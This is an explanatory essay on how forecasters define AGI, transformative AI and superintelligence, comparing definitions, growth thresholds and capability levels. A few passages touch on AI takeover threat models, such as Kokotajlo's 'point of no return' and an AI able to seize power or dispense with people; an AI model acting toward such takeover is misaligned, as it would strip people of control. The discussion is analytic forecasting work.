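# Defining AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence for forecasting

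## The three terms and what forecasting asks of them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI and superintelligence are the terms forecasters most often use for advanced AI. AGI is, roughly, AI with human-level competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly every kind of thinking.

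Anyone who forecasts AGI, transformative AI or superintelligence estimates when AI will first cross some threshold of capability or effect. The date depends heavily on where the forecaster sets that threshold. An AI that matches an average adult at most office tasks could arrive years before one that matches the best specialist in every field, and people call both AGI.

### Where the terms come from

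The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, in which he warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each set off an arms race that nobody could stop. He needed a name for AI that could replace people throughout a military economy. He defined it as systems that at least equal the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can stand in for a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The systems did not have to be conscious or copy the brain's design.

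The term spread through the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his former employee Shane Legg. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he was preparing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", thought the title too controversial, and emailed friends for alternatives. Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not much like it but used it anyway, and heard about Gubrud only some years later. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Legg, dates the suggestion to 2001. It says Legg and Goertzel popularised the term to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

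As Morris and colleagues point out, that wording leaves open which tasks and which people, and later definitions specify these differently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. *AGI*, a 2025 overview by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a working definition in which AGI automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. Few well-educated adults are experts in more than one or two things, so an AI could meet the first definition and still fall far short of METR's.

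The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied that plan, Holden Karnofsky (2016) wanted a term for AI that mattered enormously, whether or not it resembled a human mind. He roughly defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy also published a note stressing that it meant a much larger change than people usually mean by a "transformative technology".

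Because the rough version left so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a detailed one, which an AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that later gets the main credit for such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
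- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The standard source on superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest".

### Different kinds of threshold, in no fixed order

AGI and superintelligence both compare a machine with a human, but superintelligence sets the bar far above human level. As plex, Yaakov T and Worley note in *Transformative AI*, those two terms refer to capabilities, while "transformative AI" refers to the effects AI would have. Researchers could in principle establish a capability in a laboratory in an afternoon, but an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution has to happen in the world before anyone can establish it.

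Writers do not always keep the kinds separate. METR mentions definitions of AGI as AI that earns $100 billion in profits or raises world economic growth to 10% a year, which make AGI a threshold of effect. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, treats "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms and defines both in words very close to Bostrom's. A reader who takes an AGI date from someone who uses the terms this way will unknowingly get a date for superintelligence.

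Some hypothetical cases show that the definitions do not guarantee that AGI will come first, a transformed economy next and superintelligence some time later.

Suppose that in 2032 a company builds a system that does only materials science. It reads the literature, proposes compounds and designs experiments to test them. Over the next fifteen years its discoveries make energy almost free, and historians rank it with the steam engine. It cannot follow the plot of a film or run a meeting. This system would be transformative AI but not AGI, and Karnofsky defined his term to include such cases. He later named a broader version of the idea PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". According to a summary by AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, his thesis is that AI able to automate human research and development would have explosive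 effects whether or not it counted as AGI.

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that equals a skilled professional at every cognitive task, but an hour of its work costs $20,000 and the government licenses only forty organisations to use it. Ten years later, the economy looks much the same. Morris and colleagues would still call the system AGI. They hold that demonstrating the ability should be enough, because requiring deployment would make the definition depend on legal and social hurdles unrelated to what the system can do.

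This case also shows how Karnofsky's two definitions differ. If cost were no obstacle but the licensing rule still applied, the system might well be *capable* of doing work worth more than half of world wages at human prices, which satisfies the detailed definition. It would not meet the rough definition, because it would not have transformed anything.

In the last case, a company reaches AGI in March and sets a hundred thousand copies of it to work on AI research. By November it has a successor that far outclasses people in virtually every field, while shops, farms and hospitals have barely changed. Superintelligence follows AGI within months and comes before any transformation. Whether events could move this fast is disputed, but the idea is as old as the word AGI. Gubrud observed in 1997 that a machine with human-level intelligence would not tire, would have direct access to fast calculation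 and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling, so that merely to reproduce human intelligence was "probably to surpass human capability". He also expected that such machines could work on improving themselves.

So a date for one threshold does not convert into a date for another without further argument. Karnofsky made such a conversion when he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He relied partly, though not mainly, on a 2014 survey in which Müller and Bostrom asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer for the year by which such AI had a 10% chance of existing was 2024. Karnofsky reasoned that transformative AI was mostly the less restrictive concept, so it should be at least about as likely by any given date.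 That is reasonable, but it fails if the capable system exists and hardly anyone is allowed to use it. Karnofsky claimed only that AI of the surveyed kind would "likely (though not definitely)" count as transformative in the broad sense.

### What a forecast needs from a definition

A good threshold for forecasting tracks something that matters to a decision. People must also be able to reason about it from present evidence and agree on when it has been crossed.

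The decision comes first because it determines which threshold is worth forecasting. A labour ministry wants to know when AI will be able to do most paid work at a competitive price. A regulator worried about weapons may not care whether a system is general. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, argues that effects on society and particular dangerous capabilities are what matter for safety and law, and that a system can have either without being fully general.

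Reasoning from present evidence requires some vocabulary. *AI research labour* is the work of designing, coding and analysing the experiments that improve AI, whether people or machines do it. *Computing power*, or compute, is a separate input to the same research, because running experiments requires chips no matter how many researchers there are. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%, measured by how long a skilled human would need to do them. *Takeoff* is the period between one capability threshold and a much higher one. For the March AGI, it lasts eight months. A *median forecast* is the date by which a forecaster thinks a threshold is as likely as not to have been crossed or, for a group, the middle answer among its members.

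Some thresholds connect fairly directly to evidence of this sort. AISafety.info reports that the researcher Richard Ngo proposed grading AI by the length of the human tasks it can mostly do, so that a "1-second AGI" recognises objects in pictures and a "1-month AGI" develops new apps. A forecaster can plot progress on that scale and extrapolate. Using the same trend to forecast a transition comparable to the industrial revolution requires many further assumptions about cost, adoption and law. In 2016, Karnofsky looked for trends to extrapolate and found little. The most relevant work estimated when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain, which he thought was very little help in predicting when AI would be able to do anything in particular.

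To score a forecast, or act on the news that it has come true, people need to agree on when its threshold has been reached. That agreement is largely missing for AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* remarks that few people agree on what AGI is, which makes announcements about it hard to interpret. The usual remedy is to operationalise the concept by turning it into conditions that someone can check against evidence.

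These aims conflict, as Karnofsky's two definitions show. The rough one states what he cares about but is hard to check. The detailed one is easier to check, though he calls it "far from precise" and concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other. A forecaster who switches from the rough definition to the detailed one gains clarity but ends up forecasting a slightly different event.

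Legal definitions have had the same problem, and *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects some cases. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and it banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed number of operations per second, and officials had to revise the number six times within a decade as ordinary computers overtook it. Both rules were clear enough to apply, but the conditions they set stopped matching what people were worried about. A forecasting threshold tied to one benchmark score can fail in the same way.

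Timing is another difficulty, because the surest evidence of a transformation comes only after it has happened. By the time everyone agrees that it has, most of the decisions the forecast was meant to inform will have been made. Capability thresholds give earlier warning, but using them means predicting that the capability will lead to the effect.

### Whether to keep the word "AGI"

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2026 that the term "AGI" has become worse than useless. People have always defined it differently, she says, but for a long time it seemed that this might not matter. If AI advanced evenly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it would meet the various definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI turned out to be jagged, far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so it may meet different definitions at widely separated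 times.

She compares the concept to a "fuzzy cloud". A cloud is easy enough to point at from a distance, and in the early 2000s the term "AGI" was useful for distinguishing a more general kind of AI from narrow programs that read zip codes or filtered spam. She thinks present systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. She cites claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had already arrived, and more followed in September 2026, while other serious people put it a decade or more away. Three people can now discuss AGI while one means OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a brain.

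Toner's suggested replacement depends on the speaker's purpose. Someone who expects an abrupt change should name the milestone that triggers it and explain why. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which might set off an intelligence explosion, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and so could dispense with people. Someone who only means that AI still has a long way to go can say that, or use "superintelligence", which is just as fuzzy but far enough from present systems to indicate a direction.

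Morris and colleagues start from the same confusion but want to keep the word because the concept is already in use. AI companies name AGI as their goal, and some researchers use it to mark the point at which extreme risks begin. It also carries a prediction that AI will become steadily more general until it surpasses humans, with large consequences for jobs and military power. If people are going to aim at AGI and fear it, the term should mean something measurable. They propose a scale of levels instead of a single threshold. *Monday AI Radar 18*, a 2026 newsletter, also calls AGI "a useful anchoring concept" even though its meaning has drifted. It reports that the writer Benjamin Todd took four of the most useful definitions and found that the AI of the time met none of them. His exercise suggests that people can judge whether AI qualifies as AGI once they have specified a definition.

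Toner seems clearly right to object to "AGI" used without a definition. "When will AGI arrive?" is a bad forecasting question, and averaging the answers to it mixes forecasts of different events. Her argument is much weaker against a question that specifies the reference group, the tasks, the cost and the test. Her preferred milestones need the same detail. "Fully automated AI research", for instance, leaves open whether people may still choose what to study. The term "AGI" also helps forecasters draw on the older surveys and forecasts that use it, provided that someone checks what it meant in each one.

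Her exception for superintelligence seems less justified. She grants that nobody knows when it will arrive, and if takeoff lasts only months, forecasters will have very little warning before the term becomes as muddled as "AGI" is now.

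## Forecasting effects: how to define transformative AI

A forecaster has to choose an event before choosing a date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, writing for the policy research organisation RAND, divide the arrival of advanced AI into three stages:

- *Capability existence*: a system with a given ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
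- *Operational deployment*: widely used products and workflows include the ability, but society has not yet felt much effect.
- *Onset of societal transformation*: AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

They give the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both forecasts can come true, because a laboratory could build AGI in 2030 and employers could then take fifteen years to change whom they hire.

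Gaps of that length have happened before. Productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and its human authors checked it, but the figure comes from economic historians such as Paul David.) Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI has to be as slow. Software reaches users almost instantly through the cloud, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help deploy itself.

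The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence for a short gap than it looks. It counts people who tried a chatbot, which is deployment at most, while the electricity figure is about productivity, the last stage. A better reason to expect a short gap is that AI could speed up its own adoption, but this applies only to systems that can redesign a company's work as well as do it.

### AI that has caused the change and AI that could

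Most definitions of "transformative AI" place it before RAND's last stage, although the term seems to belong there because it names a technology by its effect. Karnofsky roughly defines it as AI that "precipitates" the transition, which is ambiguous about timing.

Suppose a system released in 2031 would remake the economy over forty years if AI progress then stopped. Instead, progress continues, and a system released in 2034 remakes it in five. Transformative AI could be dated to 2031, when a system first had the power to bring about the change, to 2034, when the system that did so was released, or to 2039, when the change was complete. Open Philanthropy allows for another date, when the outcome becomes more or less "locked in". Its note suggests that most effects of the industrial revolution came after 1810 but may have been essentially guaranteed by then, though nobody alive at the time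 could have used that standard to score a forecast.

A definition should therefore say whether it means AI that *has caused* the change or AI that *would be sufficient to cause it* if people used it. Statistics can show whether the change has happened, but its date depends on laws, investment and public opinion as well as on AI. Whether AI would be sufficient depends much more on the AI itself, but somebody has to judge what would happen under conditions that may never hold.

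Limits on time and effort make that judgement easier. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) studies how quickly AI might go from significant to overwhelming. It counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task only if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. For full automation, it also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. A similar rule for transformative AI would exclude the 2031 system, which needs forty years.

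### Turning a revolution into a growth rate

In a 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, quantified Karnofsky's comparison. Growth in world output rose from roughly 0.1% a year to roughly 1% over the industrial revolution, so she thinks of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Because of that condition, which Kokotajlo (2020) quotes in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, hers is a definition of sufficient AI, and the software would still count if governments banned it.

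World output now grows by 2% to 3% a year, so growth ten times faster would be 20% to 30% a year. If output grows at a yearly rate *g*, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3% growth, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30%, it is 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years.

Forecasters often call growth of this order "explosive". Davidson likewise gives roughly tenfold faster growth as an example of a transformative impact. He measures the speed of the transition by how long growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. He chose 5% because it is well above the recent rate, and he excludes years when the world is recovering from a war or disaster. At 20%, he expects people to be struggling to keep up. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

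| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years | Use as a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 times | Roughly the present rate |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 1.6 times | Start of Davidson's transition |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times | End of Davidson's transition; low end of Cotra's range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | High end of Cotra's range |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times | Christiano's one-year doubling |

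These rates are extreme by historical standards. Davidson compiled the doubling times of world output since 5000 BC. Output took 539 years to double in the period ending in 1500, 83 years in the one ending in 1870 and 33 years in the one ending in 1913. No doubling in his table was three times as fast as the one before it. A direct jump from 3% growth to 30% would make the next doubling almost nine times as fast, although growth could reach 30% through intermediate steps.

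However, a growth rate captures only part of how AI could transform an economy. Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In the long run, growth comes from expanding computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If computing power grew by 8% a year, output would eventually grow at about the same rate, far below Cotra's 20%. Most people would surely still call this a transformation, because hardly any income would come from work.

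### Naming what the AI can do

A growth target doesn't describe the AI itself. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Cotra's interviewer suggested that this made transformative AI hard to think about concretely. Cotra replied that the definition was meant to isolate what she and her colleagues cared about. When they thought about strategy, they pictured something more specific: a deep learning model, or a cluster of similar ones, that automates enough tasks to accelerate growth that much.

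One such picture is the "virtual professional" in her 2020 forecast, which AISafety.info describes as a program that can do most remote jobs. It is far easier to imagine than a growth rate, and people could test for it before the economy changed. But it is unclear whether it would make the economy grow ten times faster. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, which used a language model to classify the tasks in American jobs, finds that people could do only about 34% of them remotely. The other two-thirds include work like nursing and roofing.

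In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed. That would be an enormous gain, but growth would stop after those two doublings. To raise output further, the virtual professionals would have to improve technology or help build more physical capital. The case for calling them transformative therefore depends heavily on what they could do for research.

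In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes PASTA as AI that would automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is a capability, so people could in principle recognise it when it appeared. This makes it more practical than the part of his 2016 definition about AI scientists, which depended on a judgement historians could make only afterwards.

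Karnofsky's case for expecting explosive effects draws on economic history. In Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*, he argues that the steady growth of recent generations is unusual and cannot last, since the galaxy does not contain enough atoms to sustain it for another 10,000 years. He thinks people should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse, and that automated research could start an explosion.

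Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises the economist Ben Jones's argument that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. For example, a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years even if an AI designs it. Jones also finds that AI able to do a broad range of research tasks matters more than AI that is superintelligent at a few. PASTA is broad by definition, which partly answers his concern, but its effect on growth still depends on how much of research consists of waiting. A forecaster can treat PASTA as a good threshold and remain unsure that it would transform the economy. Forecasters who care mainly about AI research can also measure AI's contribution to it directly, through labour acceleration.

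Naming a capability makes forecasts easier to compare, but forecasters can still disagree widely. In the discussion *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch estimated when AI would be able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Their median answers were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Because they used the same threshold, the tenfold spread reflects different beliefs about AI.

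Other differences do come from the threshold. Cotra's 2020 forecast gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave it a 35% chance by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2050. Her forecast changed partly because of the surprising pace of AI progress and partly because she had lowered the threshold for what counted. Someone who plots the two forecasts together may attribute the whole shift to news about AI. Labels can also change when forecasts are cited. Sarma and colleagues, though careful about stages, report her 2020 median as a date for AGI.

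### Degrees of transformation

A forecaster can also keep the focus on effects and set several thresholds. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the existing definitions too vague. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and another covered everything between a narrow task and superintelligence. They start from *practically irreversible* change, which no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. They then grade AI by how broad and how extreme its effects could be:

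- *Narrowly transformative AI* could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- *Transformative AI* could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. A key sign would be a rise in productivity throughout the economy.
- *Radically transformative AI* could do that and also change the main measures of human progress as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

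Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to their *radically* transformative AI. An AI as important as electricity would meet their definition of transformative AI but fall well short of his. Readers who apply his definition to a forecast made with their scale will expect a new industrial revolution much too soon.

Their scale is useful for policy because it covers cases that a growth threshold misses. They think wider use of surveillance AI that already existed could permanently change policing and the power of states, perhaps with little effect on GDP. They also warn that the levels need not arrive in order. Nuclear weapons did not lead to a broader transformation, and radically transformative AI could appear without a milder version first as a warning.

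The scale is harder to use for dating when AI reaches a given level, because each level requires only the "potential" for its effects, with no limit on how long they may take or how much work people may have to do first. On a generous reading, AI has already crossed the lowest threshold and perhaps the middle one. A time limit like Davidson's would help. So would counting AI systems together, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has caused a radical transformation by itself. Historians disagree about how much the steam engine contributed to the industrial revolution.

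### GDP as a yardstick

All the growth-based thresholds use gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, usually for the whole world. Kokotajlo objects that GDP is only loosely connected to what matters most. He wants to know the date of the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different capabilities and after different delays, so there is no particular reason for them to coincide.

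He thinks the point of no return would probably come first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than human workers in many jobs, and companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. A single very capable system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be useless for that, yet it might be enough to put a political faction in power. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market. He cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output did not accelerate much until around 1850.

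A reader objected in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that growth was already rising by 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, because growth should accelerate there first, but thought most of his points still held. Christiano also disagreed with the post and still expected growth to come before the point of no return, partly because AI products could have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then profit from each generation of AI before a much better one replaced it.

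Kokotajlo calls his view a strong opinion, lightly held, and admits that the order could be the reverse. He makes a convincing case against waiting for growth to happen, and Davidson agrees that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. This delay is not an objection to Cotra's definition, because she assumes that people already use the AI wherever it is profitable. To argue against her definition, Kokotajlo needs his more speculative claim that AI might gain the skills to take power before the skills to run an economy. His argument matters less to someone who is not forecasting a loss of control, such as a pension fund that wants to know about growth and should therefore forecast it directly.

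The main argument for GDP is that people can measure it. Statistical agencies already publish it, and outsiders can follow it without access to any company's systems. Davidson also notes that it correlates with military power and technological progress. He looked for a comparable measure of what all AI systems together can do across all cognitive tasks, but found none that was easy to observe. The capability measures in his report come from a model of economic growth, but he still gives them priority and reports GDP alongside them.

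Economists also have reservations about GDP. Coyle and Poquiz, whose work Agrawal and colleagues describe, argue that it misses much of AI's impact, including free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. Another comment on Kokotajlo's post quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who observe that a major new technology can *reduce* output at first, because companies need a costly reorganisation to use it. Flat GDP is therefore poor evidence that nothing important has happened, though a rise to 20% growth would be much stronger evidence that something had. Davidson would attribute most of that rise to AI if no other cause were apparent, since he expects growth to stay steady or slow down without AI.

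Another reason to leave growth out of the definition is that including it settles a disputed question in advance. If transformative AI is by definition AI that can make growth ten times faster, it is pointless to ask whether transformative AI could do so, yet that is one of the largest disagreements in the field. An interview with Cotra by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes it as a "1,000-fold disagreement". When Agrawal and colleagues organised a conference on transformative AI in 2025, they avoided this problem by asking economists to assume a capability and work out its effects. Their example was Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", which they explain as millions of systems that equal or surpass the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster. Anthropic has also published economic scenarios that trace how different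 assumptions about AI lead to different outcomes, without attaching probabilities to them.

### Which decisions need which stage

Sarma and colleagues would choose the stage based on the decision being made and on whether acting too early or too late would be worse. They want safety and security measures to depend on a system's capabilities, because a dangerous system can do harm before it is widely used. For example, a company whose model can break into a power grid has a security problem even if it has no customers. Deployment seems the right stage for rules on liability and consumer protection, which concern products that people use.

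For labour and education policy, they think governments can follow measured economic effects, which give them more time to observe and adjust. That is sensible if the effects build up over decades, but risky if growth accelerates as quickly as Cotra's threshold implies. At 20% a year, the economy doubles in about four years, roughly the time it takes to earn a university degree. In wargames in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with their definition of AGI and the lead time they believed they had.

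An education ministry would do better to forecast two dates. The first is when AI will be capable enough that using it wherever it was profitable would raise growth in world output to 20% within five years. The second is when growth will actually reach 20%. The time between the two dates would be the ministry's estimate of how long it has to prepare.

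## Forecasting human-level capability: how to define AGI

A forecast of what AI will be *able* to do needs a description of the ability, and the usual one is some version of "as good as a human". OpenAI's charter, as Morris and colleagues quote it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is hard to apply. Suppose an AI writes better legal briefs than the average lawyer but worse ones than a partner at a leading firm, gets one brief in thirty badly wrong, and can't repair a boiler. Two people who accept OpenAI's wording could still disagree about which lawyer to compare the AI with, how many bad briefs are too many, and whether it needs to be able to repair boilers.

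### Six choices

Anyone who defines AGI has to choose which humans to compare it with (the reference group), which tasks to include, and what share of those tasks it must be able to do. They also have to decide how reliably, how fast and at what cost it must do them, and whether one system must do them all.

OpenAI doesn't specify which humans it means. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of AI researchers, is much more specific and compares AI with the median human paid to do the task in 2019. The word "paid" matters because the median adult can't write software, so an AI could match the median adult at everything and still be useless as a programmer. The year matters because by 2030 the median translator may spend her day checking an AI's translations, and comparing an AI with her would partly mean comparing AI with AI. Greenblatt (2024), in *A breakdown of AI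 capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, avoids this problem by comparing TED-AI, his milestone for AI that outdoes top experts, with experts who can use only the AI systems available by January 2023.

The main dispute about the range of tasks is whether to include physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure only cognitive ability. The 2019 survey's definition covers every task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, including those in roofing and nursing. Read literally, OpenAI's "economically valuable work" also covers physical work, but Morris and colleagues point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that it meant something narrower. Including physical work can add years to a forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues,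 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. They expected it to be able to do most of them within ten years, but gave 17 years for installing the wiring in a new house.

"Most" tasks could mean 51% of them, and it could refer to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. The 2019 definition requires more than 90% of the tasks in O\*NET, but even a specific share of tasks doesn't determine how many workers AI could replace. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks and AI can do nine of them in each job. It can then do 90% of all tasks but can't fully replace anybody. If it could instead do every task in nine jobs out of ten and none in the tenth, the share of tasks would be the same, but nine workers in ten would be replaceable.

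Reliability gets the least attention of the six, although errors add up quickly over a long job. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a twenty-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's definition requires reliability comparable to a human's or better, while OpenAI's doesn't mention it.

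The required success rate can also change the forecast date by years. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI models' performance on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person around 90 minutes, the models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. A forecaster who requires 50% success would therefore say that AI could already do the 90-minute tasks in 2024, while one who requires 99% might still be waiting in 2030. Both would be using a low standard of quality, because the researchers counted "minimally sufficient" work as a success.

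AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, includes cost in its threshold by asking when machines will do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Morris and colleagues set no cost limit, so the hypothetical $20,000-an-hour professional would count as AGI under their definition but fall far short of AI Impacts' threshold.

Conditions based on price are also awkward, because successful AI would change prices. Greenblatt at first required TED-AI to cost half as much as a top expert. He then realised that once such systems existed, wages would probably fall and computing would become more expensive until employers had little reason to prefer one over the other. An AI could therefore meet the condition and then stop meeting it because its own abilities had changed prices. He now requires a cost within a factor of five of an expert's and at least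 twice the speed. He suggests that one could instead use the prices that would have held if AI had not automated any work.

Finally, the 2019 definition covers what machines can do "collectively", so a thousand specialised programs could satisfy it together. Morris and colleagues assess the range of tasks a single system can do and require that it be able to learn new ones. If a new occupation appeared, a general system could learn it, whereas somebody would have to build another specialised program.

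A labour ministry could settle all six choices by defining AGI as a single system that can do at least 90% of the O\*NET tasks that people can do remotely. It must do each of those tasks as well as the median person paid to do it in 2025, fail no more often, take no longer and cost no more than that person's 2025 wage. This definition is clumsier than OpenAI's, but two forecasters who use it will be forecasting nearly the same event. The ministry can also see how each condition affects the forecast date. Raising the cost limit to ten times the wage, for instance, could make the date earlier but not later.

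| Definition | Reference group | Tasks | Share | Cost | One system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Economically valuable work | Most | Open | Open |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Median adult with the skill | Non-physical, including learning | Most | Open | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | All | Open | Yes |
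| 2019 survey | Median person paid for the task | All in O\*NET | Over 90% | Open | No |
| AI Impacts surveys | Human workers | Every task | All | Cheaper than workers | Open |

None of these five definitions sets a success rate.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues arrived at their definition by comparing nine earlier ones and drawing six principles from them:

- *Capabilities, not processes.* An AGI does not have to think like a human or be conscious. This rules out the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", which must literally understand things, since scientists have no agreed way to test for that.
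- *Generality and performance.* Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt so many things. Morris and colleagues reply that a system also has to be good at them.
- *Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.* Physical skills make a system more general but are not necessary. Learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help are.
- *Potential, not deployment.* A demonstration is enough.
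- *Ecological validity.* The tests should resemble tasks that people value, even when simpler tests would be easier to automate.
- *The path, not a single endpoint.* A series of levels is more useful than one finishing line, as it is for self-driving cars.

They then grade AI systems on two scales. Generality is either narrow (a clearly defined set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks). Performance has five levels above "No AI". An *Emerging* system performs as well as an unskilled human or slightly better. *Competent*, *Expert* and *Exceptional* systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a *Superhuman* system outperforms everyone. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks. The chess program Deep Blue was Exceptional but narrow. ChatGPT, as of September 2023, was general but only Emerging, because it was Competent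 at only a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code.

The scale shows how far apart existing definitions are. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's AGI at Emerging, most other definitions at Competent and OpenAI's at Exceptional. So two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may be using definitions three levels apart, yet agree entirely about what the AI can do. Their placement of OpenAI's definition is debatable, since "outperform humans" could just as well mean outperforming the typical worker.

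The scale has two weaknesses as a threshold for a forecast. The first is that it lacks a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tests, which they have not built. Until somebody builds one, whether a system can do "most cognitive tasks" is a matter of opinion.

The other is that "Competent" sounds much easier to reach than it is. The definition compares an AI on each skill only with adults who have that skill, so the reference group changes from task to task. A Competent AGI has to write contracts as well as the median contract lawyer, translate Finnish as well as the median Finnish translator, and meet the same standard in most other human skills, which no human comes close to doing. A reader who takes "50th percentile" to mean an average person will expect Competent AGI far too early.

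### Scoring an AI on tests of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing AI with one well-educated adult and leaving out specialised professional knowledge. They also list what to test, which Morris and colleagues do not. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on test results. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

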